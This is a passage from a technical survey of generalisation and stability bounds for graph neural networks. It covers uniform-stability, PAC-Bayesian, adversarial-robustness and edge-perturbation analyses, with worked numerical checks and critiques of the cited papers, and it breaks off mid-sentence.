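Verma and Zhang trained single-layer networks with four filters on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They used ELU, a cross-entropy loss, one sample per step, η = 1 and 100 passes over the training data. With 140 labelled nodes, that is 14,000 steps, and 1.1^14,000 has 580 digits.

On all three datasets, the gap between training and test loss was much larger for A + I than for the normalised filters. These results appear only as curves, without tabulated values. A second experiment compared two training runs that differed in one training sample but had the same initial weights and random seed. The distance between the two runs' weights became large for A + I and soon settled at a fixed value for the normalised filters. This distance is the Δ_t of the recursion, so the experiment directly tests the middle of the proof.

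The results match the predicted ranking but not the predicted growth. The generalisation gap levelled off during training, and the distance between weights fell for a while before settling. Verma and Zhang attribute both mismatches to their bounds being pessimistic. One likely reason is that the proof allows the largest possible gradient at every step, whereas gradients shrink as a network fits its training data.

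Using η = 1 for every filter also makes the comparison hard to interpret. Multiplying P by a constant c has the same effect on training as multiplying the step size by c² and the initial weights by c. If every node has four neighbours, A + I is five times the GCN matrix, so a step size of 1 with A + I corresponds to a step size of 25 with the GCN matrix. The same equivalence holds in the theorem, where η and λ appear only as ηλ². The experiment may therefore show mainly that large steps make training erratic. Tuning the step size separately for each filter would test whether the graph structure also matters.

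### The extension to deep networks

In a deep network, the weights of every layer differ between the two runs, and so do the hidden features that each later layer receives. Yang and colleagues derive a recursive formula for the gradients and track both differences through the layers. They assume that every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most B throughout training and that the activation maps 0 to 0. They measure the features by |X|, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

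For K layers in total and an activation with slope at most 1, let q = B‖P‖. The distance between the two runs then grows by at most a factor of 1 + η(Kκ_1 + κ_2) per step, where

κ_1 = (ν_ℓ + α_ℓν_σ) · q^(2K−2) · ‖P‖²|X|² + α_ℓ · q^(K−2) · ‖P‖²|X|

κ_2 = ν_σ · q^(K−1) · ‖P‖²|X|² · (1 + 2q + … + (K − 1)q^(K−2)).

The uniform stability constant is at most

(Kηα_ℓ² · q^(2K−2) · ‖P‖²|X|² / m) · Σ_(t=1…T) (1 + η(Kκ_1 + κ_2))^(t−1).

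The highest power of ‖P‖ in the growth factor is 2K, so the bound grows as ‖P‖^(2TK) over T steps. Yang and colleagues write the exponent as 2T(K + 1) because they count only hidden layers. For a single layer, the exponent reduces to Verma and Zhang's 2T.

This bound is even further from practical values than the one-layer version. Suppose every node in Cora has a feature vector of length 1, so that |X|² = 2,708. With five layers, η = 0.01 and all other constants equal to 1, including ‖P‖, the bound allows the distance to grow up to 545-fold per step. Over 200 steps, that compounds to a factor with 548 digits.

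The feature length |X| also weakens the conclusion about graph size. Yang and colleagues state that the gap shrinks as 1/√m if ‖P‖ does not depend on the number of nodes n. But if each node has features of length 1, then |X|² = n, and the factor in front of the sum contains n/m. There are at least as many nodes as training samples, so this ratio never falls below 1 and the bound does not approach zero. Even for symmetric filters, the conclusion requires |X| to stay fixed as the graph grows. Cong and colleagues avoid |X| by using the length of the longest feature vector at any node, but their bound gains a factor of up to √d_max per layer.

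### Measurements on five layers

Yang and colleagues compared the GCN matrix with D^(−1) A + I in five-layer networks with 32 hidden units per layer, trained for 200 iterations on the standard data splits. Their table lists training losses of 1.488 to 3.206 and test losses of 0.023 to 0.235. The two columns look swapped, because networks trained on so few labelled nodes normally fit those nodes closely and do worse on others. The table below therefore puts the smaller loss under training.

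| Dataset | Matrix | Spectral norm | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN matrix | 1 | 0.136 | 1.488 | 1.352 |
| Cora | D^(−1) A + I | 4.746 | 0.118 | 1.914 | 1.796 |
| Citeseer | GCN matrix | 1 | 0.235 | 2.896 | 2.661 |
| Citeseer | D^(−1) A + I | 4.690 | 0.145 | 3.206 | 3.061 |
| Pubmed | GCN matrix | 1 | 0.023 | 1.594 | 1.571 |
| Pubmed | D^(−1) A + I | 7.131 | 0.037 | 2.534 | 2.497 |

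The matrix with the larger spectral norm had the larger gap on every dataset, as the theory predicts. The gap was larger by 33 per cent on Cora, 15 per cent on Citeseer and 59 per cent on Pubmed. On Cora, however, the term ‖P‖^(2TK) differs between the two matrices by a factor with more than 1,300 digits, which is far more than the difference in the gap. The spectral norm also does not explain why the increase was twice as large on Cora as on Citeseer, where the norms are almost equal.

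These gaps partly reflect overconfidence. A classifier that gave every class the same probability would have a cross-entropy of 1.79 on Citeseer and 1.10 on Pubmed, and all four networks on those datasets had higher test losses. Such losses arise when a network assigns very low probability to the correct class at some nodes, which can happen even if most predictions are right. A larger gap in loss therefore does not necessarily mean a larger gap in accuracy.

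The two matrices differ in more than their spectral norms. D^(−1) A + I also keeps more of each node's own features. Its largest eigenvalue is 2, so five layers multiply the component along its leading eigenvector by 32, leaving aside the effect of the weights. This growth could produce extreme scores and high test losses. Yang and colleagues did not test half the matrix, which would remove the difference in largest eigenvalue and still have a spectral norm of 2.37 on Cora.

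The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. The proof depends on one sample out of m having an effect of only about 1/m on the step, as it does on the average gradient. Adam's first step has nearly the same size for every weight and depends mainly on the gradient's sign. If a gradient is close to zero, one sample can reverse that sign and change the step by about 2η, however large m is. The experiments therefore test whether the spectral norm is a useful guide in practice, but they do not test the proved bound.

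Yang and colleagues also found larger gaps when they doubled the width from 32 to 64. They attribute this to B, since a wider matrix with entries of a given maximum size can have a larger spectral norm. But standard initialisation makes the entries smaller as the width increases. Cong and colleagues note that the expected spectral norm at initialisation is at most 1 + √(d_out/d_in) for input width d_in and output width d_out. For a square matrix, this limit is 2 at any width, so Yang and colleagues' explanation holds only if training increases the spectral norm more in wider matrices.

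### Does depth help?

Yang and colleagues tested networks with one to five hidden layers and found that the gap grew with depth for both filters on all three datasets. They say Cong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that deeper models improve stability and reduce generalisation error. But Cong and colleagues also state that the gap grows exponentially with the number of layers in ordinary GCNs. The two papers therefore agree on the gap, and Cong and colleagues base their case for depth on other evidence.

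Part of that evidence concerns training error. Deeper GCNs can distinguish more kinds of neighbourhood. If each node has at least d neighbours and binary features, a K-layer network can tell apart at least 2(d − 1)^(K−1) of them, or 32 for d = 5 and K = 3. On Cora, GCNs of every tested depth reached high training accuracy once Cong and colleagues removed dropout and weight decay, two techniques that limit overfitting. The deeper networks needed more training steps and did worse on validation data. In their bound, depth increases the gap both directly, through a factor of max(1, √d_max · B)^K, and indirectly, through the extra steps. (They state that depth does no harm if B is at most 1, but by their own formula B must be at most 1/√d_max.)

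Test loss is the sum of training loss and the gap, so a design with a larger gap can still perform better. For the same number of training steps, their theory gives APPNP the smallest gap, the ordinary GCN a larger one and the GCN with residual connections the largest. They observed this order on synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes, but test scores on ogbn-arxiv followed a different order.

| Network | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
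|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.02 | 71.56 | 71.28 | 70.28 | 69.37 |
| GCN with residual connections | 70.66 | 72.41 | 72.56 | 72.46 | 72.11 |
| APPNP (α = 0.9) | 67.38 | 68.02 | 66.62 | 67.43 | 67.42 |
| Decoupled GCN | 71.21 | 72.29 | 72.39 | 72.63 | 72.41 |

APPNP has the smallest predicted gap and the lowest scores. Cong and colleagues attribute the low scores to the limited range of functions it can fit, since all its propagation steps share one weight matrix. Residual connections improve the GCN at every depth from four layers onwards, despite the larger predicted gap. *Generalization of Geometric Graph Neural Networks with Lipschitz Loss Functions* (2024) found the same trade-off in tests on an arXiv citation dataset. The gap increased with the number of layers and hidden units, but single-layer networks reached only about 60 per cent test accuracy.

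Cong and colleagues designed the decoupled GCN to gain depth without multiplying many weight matrices together. It computes PX, P²X and so on up to P^K X, applies a separate weight matrix to each, and adds the results with learned coefficients. It scored best at 12 layers, a depth at which the ordinary GCN's score had already declined.

Their bound for this design no longer contains B^K but still contains (√d_max)^K, because the proof bounds each multiplication by P separately. The decoupled design has no activations between multiplications, so the proof could instead bound them together as a single power of P. For a symmetrically normalised matrix, the maximum row sum of any power is at most √(d_max/d_min), as shown earlier. Using this limit removes the exponential dependence on depth from the constants in their bound, although the growth with training steps remains.

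## Generalisation bounds from degree and spectral norm

The uniform-stability bounds grow with every training step because their proofs cover all of training. PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are based only on the finished network and depend on how much random noise can be added to its weights before its predictions change. They cover networks with many layers. Between 2020 and 2023, the part of the GCN bound that comes from the graph fell from an exponential in the depth to 1.

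### Adding noise to the weights

A network that works only at one exact setting of its weights may store a great deal of detail about the training set in those weights. A network can memorise less when many nearby settings work equally well, because its weights then need less precision.

The theory compares two distributions over weights. The prior must not depend on the training data, and here it is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The posterior is the same Gaussian recentred on the trained weights w. The KL divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is |w|²/(2σ²).

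Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training samples,

test error ≤ share of training samples with margin at most γ + √((2·KL + ln(8m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))).

For the 600 graphs of ENZYMES, with |w| = 10 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.31 for σ = 1 and 2.9 for σ = 0.1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at σ = 0.1. The bound depends on the largest σ that keeps the scores within γ/4. If a graph doubles the effect of weight noise on the scores, σ must be halved and the square root roughly doubles. The propagation matrix affects the bound through σ, and its contribution is called the graph factor below.

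### The graph factor in three papers

The three analyses concern graph classification. The network has K layers. The first K − 1 are propagation layers, and the last is a readout layer that averages the node vectors and applies a final weight matrix.

The 2020 bound of Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels. According to Ju and colleagues, this bound has a graph factor of d^(K−1), where d is the maximum degree. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, by Liao, Urtasun and Zemel, reduced the factor for a GCN to d^((K−1)/2), where d is the maximum degree plus one. On graphs without edges, d is 1 and their bound becomes the known one for ordinary networks. Ju and colleagues obtained a factor of 1 for a GCN on every graph.

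The table evaluates the factors on the star with nine leaves, with d = 10 and K = 4.

| Network | Garg and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | d^(K−1) = 1,000 | d^((K−1)/2) = 32 | 1 |
| Message passing with P = A | d^(K−1) = 1,000 | d^(K−1) = 1,000 | ‖A‖^(K−1) = 27 |
| GIN | no result | no result | average of ‖A‖, …, ‖A‖^(K−1) = 13 |
| GraphSAGE, mean version | no result | no result | ‖D^(−1) A‖^(K−1) = 27 |

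These bounds shrink as 1/√m, where m is the number of training graphs, so removing a factor of 32 from a bound cuts the number of graphs needed for the same guarantee about a thousandfold.

### Why the degree disappears

Liao and colleagues follow the longest feature vector at any node. One multiplication by the GCN matrix can lengthen it by at most the maximum row sum, which is at most √d, and K − 1 multiplications give d^((K−1)/2). They chose this measure because ReLU can increase a matrix's spectral norm, which breaks a layer-by-layer argument based on the spectral norm of the features. For example:

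```
H =  1   1      spectral norm 1.41      ReLU(H) =  1  1      spectral norm 1.62
     1  -1                                         1  0
```

The total length |H|, used in the earlier bounds, avoids this problem because ReLU never increases it. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, base their proof on it. |H| does grow with the number of nodes n, but the averaging at readout cancels this growth. If no node's features are longer than B, then

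|X| ≤ √n · B

|average of the rows of H| ≤ |H| / √n.

The second line holds because the averaging vector (1/n, …, 1/n) has length 1/√n. Propagation contributes ‖P‖^(K−1) between the two lines, so the graph's total contribution is ‖P‖^(K−1) · B, or just B for a GCN. For weight changes ΔW_i no larger than 1/K of each weight matrix's norm, Sun and Lin's version of the argument gives

change in output ≤ e · ‖P‖^(K−1) · B · ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖ · Σ_i ‖ΔW_i‖/‖W_i‖.

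The constant e (about 2.72) comes from (1 + 1/K)^K, the most that such changes can add to the product of the norms.

The published theorems partly lose this cancellation, because Ju and colleagues, like Sun and Lin, state their final bounds in terms of the spectral norm of the feature matrix X rather than |X|/√n. If all n nodes have the same feature vector of length 1, the spectral norm is √n, whereas |X|/√n is 1. For a ring of 100 such nodes and K = 3, the graph and features together contribute 10 to the newer bounds but only 3 to the bound of Liao and colleagues. Keeping |X|/√n avoids the loss, and *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this by limiting each node's features separately.

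The older measure is better for networks that average over neighbours. The maximum row sum of D^(−1) A is 1, so the factor is 1 at any depth, compared with 27 in the last row of the table.

### The theorem and its lower bound

In the theorem of Ju and colleagues, s_i limits the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, s_i r_i limits the square root of the sum of its squared entries, h_i is the layer's width and M is the largest possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

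expected loss ≤ (1 + ε) · training loss + Σ_i √(C M h_i r_i² · ‖X‖² ‖P‖^(2(K−1)) · s_1² ⋯ s_K² / m) + O(ln(1/δ) / m^(3/4)).

Here ε is a small positive constant, and the bound uses the largest value of ‖X‖²‖P‖^(2(K−1)) over all graphs that can occur. C depends on the activations and the loss, and it grows as K³ if their slopes are at most 1. The activations must have smooth first and second derivatives, which allows tanh but not ReLU. Sun and Lin's proof covers ReLU.

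Ju and colleagues also construct a case in which the gap really does grow as ‖P‖^(K−1). The graph is complete and has self-loops, P is its unnormalised adjacency matrix (all ones), and the network has no activations. Every sample has identical features, and a fair coin decides its label. The network therefore gives every sample the same output, whose size is n^(K−1) times the norm of the product of the weight matrices. With suitable weights, the loss for one label exceeds the loss for the other by an amount proportional to this output. In a training set of m samples, the labels typically miss an even split by about 1/√m. With probability at least 0.1, the gap is then at least a constant times

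‖P‖^(K−1) · s_1 ⋯ s_K / √m.

Therefore, no general bound can have a lower power of ‖P‖. But the example cannot show that the spectral norm is a better measure than the degree, because both the spectral norm and the maximum row sum equal n on this graph. The upper and lower bounds also match only if ‖X‖ and M are treated as constants. In the example, ‖X‖ is √n and the largest loss grows with the output, so the upper bound is much larger than the lower one.

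Ju and colleagues compared the bounds numerically by training GCNs and message-passing networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers on three collections of collaboration graphs. In IMDB-B and IMDB-M, the nodes are actors and the label is a film genre. In COLLAB, each graph contains a researcher and their collaborators, and the label is a field of physics. The new bound was smaller than both older ones in every case. COLLAB is a favourable case for the new bound because the central researcher is linked to everyone else, so the maximum degree is as high as possible.

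The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the networks used ReLU, which the new theorem does not cover. Second, when Ju and colleagues restate the bound of Liao and colleagues, they use the spectral norm of X where the original needs only the length of the longest node vector. The features here were one-hot codes of the node degrees, so every node vector has length 1, while the spectral norm is the square root of the number of nodes that share the most common degree. The substitution enlarges the older bound, though by much less than the powers of d do in deep networks.

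### Measuring the effect of noise directly

Ju and colleagues accept that their worst-case bound gives no useful guarantee for deep networks. They get much closer to observed gaps by measuring the effect of weight noise on the actual data. The relevant quantity is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For noise with standard deviation σ,

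average change in loss ≈ ½ σ² · trace of the Hessian.

The first-derivative terms average to zero because positive and negative noise are equally likely. More noise raises the remaining second-derivative term, which is proportional to σ², but lowers the KL divergence, which is proportional to 1/σ². A sum of the form aσ² + b/σ² has a minimum of 2√(ab), so the best choice of σ gives each layer a term of about √(M · trace · s_i² r_i² / m).

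The Hessian measure was on the same scale as the observed generalisation gaps, whereas a bound based only on norms was orders of magnitude larger. In tests on GCNs and two versions of GIN, the gap grew sublinearly with depth, and the measure reproduced this trend. The measure is an estimate, not a guarantee, because the theorem requires the largest trace over every graph that could occur, which nobody can compute from a sample.

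Ju and colleagues also turned the measure into a training method. At each step they add random noise to one copy of the weights, subtract the same noise from another, and average the two gradients. They used the method to fine-tune pretrained five-layer GINs on five molecular datasets, and it beat the best of five other regularisation methods by 0.4 to 1.4 points of ROC-AUC, a ranking score on which chance is 50. The experiment supports the link between noise tolerance and generalisation, but it does not test the effect of the spectral norm of P, which was the same for every method.

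### Node classification

Node classification does not average over nodes, so the √n in |X| ≤ √n · B does not cancel. For one node's output on a graph the size of Cora, the total-length argument gives a factor of √n ≈ 52. Bounding the length of the longest node vector instead gives a factor of the maximum row sum to the power K, where K now counts only propagation layers.

The per-node argument used earlier for changes to the features gives a tighter bound. Weight noise adds a new change in every layer, but the bound on each change contains the same power P^K, so the graph factor is the maximum row sum of P^K. For the GCN matrix, this sum is at most √((d_max + 1)/(d_min + 1)) at any depth, so the bound on the graph factor depends only on how uneven the degrees are and no longer grows exponentially with depth. With three layers on the nine-leaf star, the graph factor is 1.8, compared with 3.2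 from the total-length argument.

This controls the effect of weight noise, but a generalisation theorem also needs a model of the data that accounts for the nodes of one graph not being independent samples. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification*, use transductive Rademacher complexity. Like Cong and colleagues, they assume that only the choice of the m labelled nodes from all n is random. Their bound shrinks at the slower of the rates 1/√m and 1/√(n − m), so it is weak when few nodes have labels or few remain for testing. The generalisation gap in their experiments was also large at both extremes.

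Their graph factor is the maximum row sum of P, raised to the power K. On the star with K = 3, it is 1,000 for A + I, compared with the 27 and 1 found earlier for symmetric and random-walk normalisation. For a linear network they obtain the smaller row sum of P^K, and they suggest that this explains why linear models can match or outperform nonlinear ones. At least part of the difference between the linear and nonlinear bounds comes from the proof, because the earlier per-node bound on feature changes uses the row sum of P^K even for ReLU networks.

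### Bounds on error under attack

Robust error is the share of samples that at least one permitted attack makes the network misclassify. Wen and colleagues bound the difference between robust training and test errors when an attacker can change every node's features by up to ε. The attack adds a term to the bound that is proportional to ε and can grow with the number of features. If each of Cora's 1,433 features can change by ε, the Euclidean length of a node's change can reach about 38ε. Limiting the sum of absolute weights in the first layer, instead of their Euclidean length, removes this factor.

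They tested adversarially trained GCNs on six datasets and measured the absolute difference between training and test accuracy under attack. Penalising the absolute size of the first-layer weights reduced this gap. In six-layer networks, A + I gave larger gaps than the normalised matrices. As depth increased, the gap rose and then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to over-smoothing. A small gap can accompany poor accuracy, since a network that gave every node the same class would do about equally badly on training and test nodes.

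Sun and Lin let the attacker change X by a matrix of spectral norm at most ε and also replace the graph with any other graph. For a GCN, their bound differs from the one without an attack only in that B becomes B + ε. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound rises by about 10 per cent. The number of edges the attacker can change does not affect the bound, because the GCN matrix of any graph has a spectral norm of 1.

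Sun and Lin conclude that one can ignore edge attacks in the generalisation bound and focus on the training error the attacks cause. That is correct, but all of the damage may appear in the training error. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and every node has the same features. An attacker who can choose any graph can make every sample a complete graph. A GCN with an averaging readout then gives the same output for every sample, so it misclassifies at least half of them. The robust error is therefore at least about 50 per cent in both training and testing, and the bound on the difference between them still holds but offers no protection.

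Liang and colleagues tighten the bound in another way, by replacing a factor of h·ln(Kh) under the square root with the number of classes. The original factor, for K layers of width h, arises because earlier proofs control noise in every weight. But the output has only one score per class, so to first order few directions in weight space affect it. With four layers of width 128 and two classes, the replacement makes the main term about 20 times smaller.

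Two steps in the argument need more support. First, the proof sets the change in output equal to the first derivatives times the noise, which is not exact when several layers change at once. For a product of two weights, for example, it leaves out the product of their noise terms. Second, the few important directions differ between graphs, while the PAC-Bayesian theorem requires one noise distribution for all graphs. Over many graphs, these directions could span most of the weight space.

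### When every graph has the same factor

The graph factor can be 1 whether the graph is helpful or harmful. Suppose that nodes of two classes have the feature +1 or −1 plus independent noise, and every node has four neighbours. The GCN matrix averages each node with its neighbours at weights of 1/5, and its spectral norm is 1 regardless of which nodes are connected. If all neighbours share the node's class, the signal stays at ±1 and the noise shrinks by a factor of √5, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.2 times what it was without the graph. If two neighbours belong to each class, the signal falls to ±0.2, and the ratio is 0.45 times what it was without the graph.

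The bounds reflect this difference only through the trained network, so the graph factor alone cannot reveal it before training. To reach the same margin on the second graph, the weights must enlarge the signal five times as much, and the product of the weight norms in the bound grows accordingly. If the weights stay small, the training error rises instead.

One way to bring in the labels is to assume a model of how they relate to the edges. *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, by Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar, examines transductive Rademacher bounds under stochastic block models, random graphs in which the chance of an edge depends on the classes of its two nodes. In the example above, if a share q of each node's neighbourhood (including the node itself) belongs to its own class, the average signal after propagation is 2q − 1 times the original.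 A theory that uses the propagated features PX can therefore account for how well the edges fit the classes, which ‖P‖ does not measure.

Yi (2026), in *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks*, instead changes the noise, giving less to weights that strongly affect the output. The graph's neighbourhoods or eigenvectors help determine how much each weight receives. Yi criticises existing bounds for using only coarse quantities such as the maximum degree or the largest absolute eigenvalue. Yi also states that self-loops remove the negative eigenvalues of the GCN matrix. This is false in general, since the matrix for the nine-leaf star has an eigenvalue of −0.4. Any result that relies on eigenvalues between 0 and 1 would need correcting.

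Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound ‖P'‖ ≤ 1 on the attacked matrix P' is the same whichever edges the attacker edits. They propose studying the difference P' − P, which is zero when the graph is unchanged and otherwise varies with the edits.

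## How changing an edge changes the output

An edit to the graph changes the propagation operator from P to P'. The spectral norm ‖P' − P‖ limits the new change that the edit introduces in each layer, and ‖P‖ limits how much later layers amplify it. For a GCN, ‖P‖ is 1 on every graph, so the limit on how far the output can move differs between edits only because ‖P' − P‖ does.

For example, joining the two ends of a three-node path leaves the largest eigenvalue of the GCN matrix at 1. But all three nodes then compute the same average, so the second eigenvalue falls from 1/2 to 0. The change in the matrix, ‖P − P'‖, is 0.5.

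### The bound for K layers

Suppose a trained network runs on both graphs with the same features X and the same weights. Let H and H' be the features that enter a given layer in the two runs. After propagation, their difference is

PH − P'H' = (P − P')H + P'(H − H').

The first term is the change introduced at this layer, and its length is at most ‖P − P'‖ · |H|. The second is the change carried over from earlier layers, and its length is at most C · |H − H'|, where C is an upper bound on both ‖P‖ and ‖P'‖. As in the bound for feature changes, the weights and the ReLU then multiply the length of the difference by at most ‖W‖. The features also grow by at most a factor of C‖W‖ per layer.

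The new change from any one layer therefore picks up a factor of C from each of the other K − 1 layers. Adding the contributions of all K layers gives

|output on P − output on P'| ≤ K · C^(K−1) · ‖P − P'‖ · ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖ · |X|.

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, derived this bound for the GCN, where C = 1. (Their theorem has √K, but their proof gives K.) Unlike the earlier bound for changes to node features, the bound is zero when the graph stays the same, and it depends on which edges change.

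The bound can be loose. On the three-node path with two layers and no weights or activations, the bound on the output change is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for an input of length 1, but the true maximum is ‖P² − P'²‖ = 0.25.

With enough layers, the bound gives no information at all. Each output has a length of at most C^K · ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖ · |X|, so two outputs can never differ by more than twice that amount. The edit bound is below this trivial limit only if

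‖P − P'‖ < 2C/K.

For a GCN the threshold is 2/K, and the edit to the three-node path reaches it at four layers.

### Edits to the adjacency matrix

Adding or removing one edge changes two entries of A by 1, and this change has a spectral norm of 1 wherever the edge lies. The norm of several edits combined depends on whether they share nodes. If no two edits share a node, the norm is still 1. If k edits all involve the same node, they form a star and the norm is √k. Adding every edge among r nodes that had no edges between them gives a norm of r − 1.

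Gany, Landrier and colleagues measured ‖A − A'‖ after deleting edges from Cora and from 20 MUTAG molecules (*On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, 2026). For MUTAG, the table gives the largest value across the 20 molecules.

| Deleted edges | Cora | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 4.23 | 1.27 |
| 10%, chosen by a gradient attack to harm predictions | 3.77 | 1.41 |
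| 10%, within densely connected cores | 9.20 | 1.55 |
| 10%, lying on many shortest paths | 7.50 | 1.66 |
| 50%, lying on many shortest paths | 12.92 | 2.44 |

The best-connected paper in Cora can explain most of the first value for that dataset. It has 168 neighbours and loses about 17 of them on average, and a star with 17 edges has a norm of 4.1. The gradient attack produced the smallest change in the Cora column, although it was the only method designed to damage predictions.

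Gany and colleagues also asked when the edit bound for a GIN is below the trivial limit. They set C = d_max + 1, which is 169 for Cora and 4 for MUTAG. For every edit in the table, the bound for Cora stayed below the limit to a depth of at least 26 layers, but the bound for MUTAG was not below it at eight layers.

The wide margin on Cora comes partly from this choice of C, which covers every graph with the same maximum degree. The spectral norms of the two graphs being compared are enough. For A + I on Cora, the norm could be as low as √168 + 1 ≈ 14. The threshold at eight layers would then be 3.5, below all five values in the table.

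Gany and colleagues found no useful bound for graph attention networks, which compute the entries of P from the node features. Their bound for a single-head version is never below the trivial limit. It assumes that attention changes as much as possible at every node that gains or loses a neighbour, even if that neighbour receives almost no attention.

### Edits to a normalised matrix

In the GCN matrix, the edge between nodes u and v has weight 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)), which is 1/3 if both nodes have degree 2 and 1/51 if both have degree 50. Removing the edge also raises the weights of the two nodes' self-loops and other edges. According to *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026), attention has a similar side effect, but a plain sum over neighbours does not.

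The table gives all the changes caused by removing one edge, assuming that the endpoints share no neighbours and their neighbours have the same degree as the endpoints.

| Change in the GCN matrix | Degree 2 | Degree 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the removed edge | −0.333 | −0.0196 |
| Self-loop of each endpoint | +0.167 | +0.0004 |
| Each surviving edge of an endpoint | +0.075 | +0.0002 |
| Sum of absolute changes in an endpoint's row | 0.575 | 0.0296 |
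| Spectral norm of the whole change | 0.511 | 0.0201 |

Measured by spectral norm, the edit between low-degree nodes is 25 times as large as the edit between high-degree nodes. When an endpoint has degree 50, the 49 edges that remain after the deletion account for about a third of the change in its row, but they hardly affect the spectral norm.

One low-degree endpoint is enough to make an edit large. If we cut a leaf off the star with nine leaves, the removed edge has a weight of only 0.22, but the leaf now keeps all of its own features instead of half, and the spectral norm of the change is 0.59. As the hub gains more leaves, the weight of the removed edge approaches zero, but the leaf's self-loop still changes by 1/2. The spectral norm is at least as large as the largest change in any entry, so it stays at 0.5 or above.

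### Bounds in terms of degree

Kenlay and colleagues' 2020 paper covers edits that leave every degree unchanged. A double edge rewiring deletes the edges u–v and u'–v' and adds u–u' and v–v'. Each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains another, so no other weight changes. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is at most its maximum row sum, which gives

‖P − P'‖ ≤ max over nodes u of 2R_u / √((d_u + 1)(δ_u + 1)).

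Here R_u is the number of rewirings that involve u, and δ_u is the smallest degree among the neighbours that u loses or gains. For a single rewiring, the bound is exactly 2/3 among nodes of degree 2 and exactly 2/51 among nodes of degree 50.

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, extended the result to arbitrary additions and deletions. They use symmetric normalisation without self-loops and assume that no node is isolated before or after the edits. With primes for degrees in the new graph, the absolute changes in row u add up to

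Σ over deleted edges 1/√(d_u d_v) + Σ over added edges 1/√(d'_u d'_v) + Σ over kept edges |1/√(d_u d_v) − 1/√(d'_u d'_v)|.

To obtain a bound from degrees alone, let u lose a_u edges and gain b_u, and let δ_u be the smallest degree among its neighbours. Let α_u be the largest relative change in degree at u or any of its neighbours. If every α_u is below 1, then

‖P − P'‖ ≤ max over u of [ a_u/√(d_u δ_u) + b_u/√(d'_u δ'_u) + (α_u/(1 − α_u)) · (d_u − a_u)/√(d_u δ_u) ].

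For one edge deleted from a graph where every node has degree 2, the bound is 1 and the true norm is 0.57. If every node has degree 50, the bound is 0.04 and the true norm is 0.02. The bound is small if the edits involve high-degree nodes with high-degree neighbours and no node is involved in many edits.

*ASEHybrid* (2026) gives a simpler bound for the GCN matrix. For k edits, the bound is a constant times k/d̃_min, where d̃_min is the smallest degree counting the self-loop and the constant depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest degrees. The bound is the same whether the k edits are all at one node or spread over the graph, and a single node with one neighbour makes d̃_min at most 2.

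Kenlay and colleagues tested the 2021 bounds on random graphs with 100 nodes, editing 10 per cent of the edges and applying a fixed smoothing filter to noisy node values. The spectral norm and the maximum row sum of the change were closely correlated (r = 0.90). A gradient attack caused the largest changes in the filter's output. On graphs with hubs, it mostly targeted low-degree nodes, and on graphs where every node had degree 3, it tended to add edges next to one another. The degree-based bound was loosest on the graphs with hubs.

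The tests exclude runs in which some node's degree at least doubled, because the theorem does not apply to them. Adding one edge to a leaf doubles its degree, so the tests miss some of the edits to which a normalised matrix is most sensitive.

### The average change

The spectral norm measures an edit's effect on the input it changes most, and real features may be very different from that input. In *ST-GFM* (2026), a forecasting model for sensor networks, randomly removing 5 to 50 per cent of the edges changed the first layer's output by about 3 per cent of the spectral-norm bound.

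Zhang and colleagues replace the worst input with an average over inputs. Let E = P' − P, let x be one feature's values across all nodes, and let M_ij be the average of x_i x_j over the features. Since |Ex|² = xᵀEᵀEx,

average of |Ex|² = Σ_ij M_ij (EᵀE)_ij.

The formula is exact for one multiplication by P and depends on the distribution of the features only through the averages M_ij. It also holds for linear networks with several propagation steps if E is the difference between the powers of P before and after the edge changes.

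If an edit changes the propagation matrix by E, it changes the output for an input x by Ex. When x has length 1 and a uniformly random direction, the average squared length of Ex is the sum of the squared entries of E divided by the number of nodes. For one edge edit to the adjacency matrix of a graph the size of Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, this average is 2/2,708. The typical change is the square root of that, about 0.027, compared with 1 in the worst case.

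For deeper networks, the layer-by-layer argument can use the actual features in the first layer, which gives

C^(K−1) · ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖ · ( |EX| + (K − 1) · ‖E‖ · |X| ).

Zhang and colleagues state a smaller bound for the average squared change, with a depth factor of K instead of K². Their proof assumes that the squared length of a sum is at most the sum of the squared lengths, which is false when the two vectors being added point the same way. A single-node graph is a counterexample to the bound. Reducing its self-loop weight from C to C − ε changes the output of K linear layers by about K · C^(K−1) · ε, so the squared change has a factor of K².

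### Edits that share a node

For P = A, the average formula separates into contributions from single edits and from pairs of edits. Let s be 1 for an added edge and −1 for a deleted one. Then

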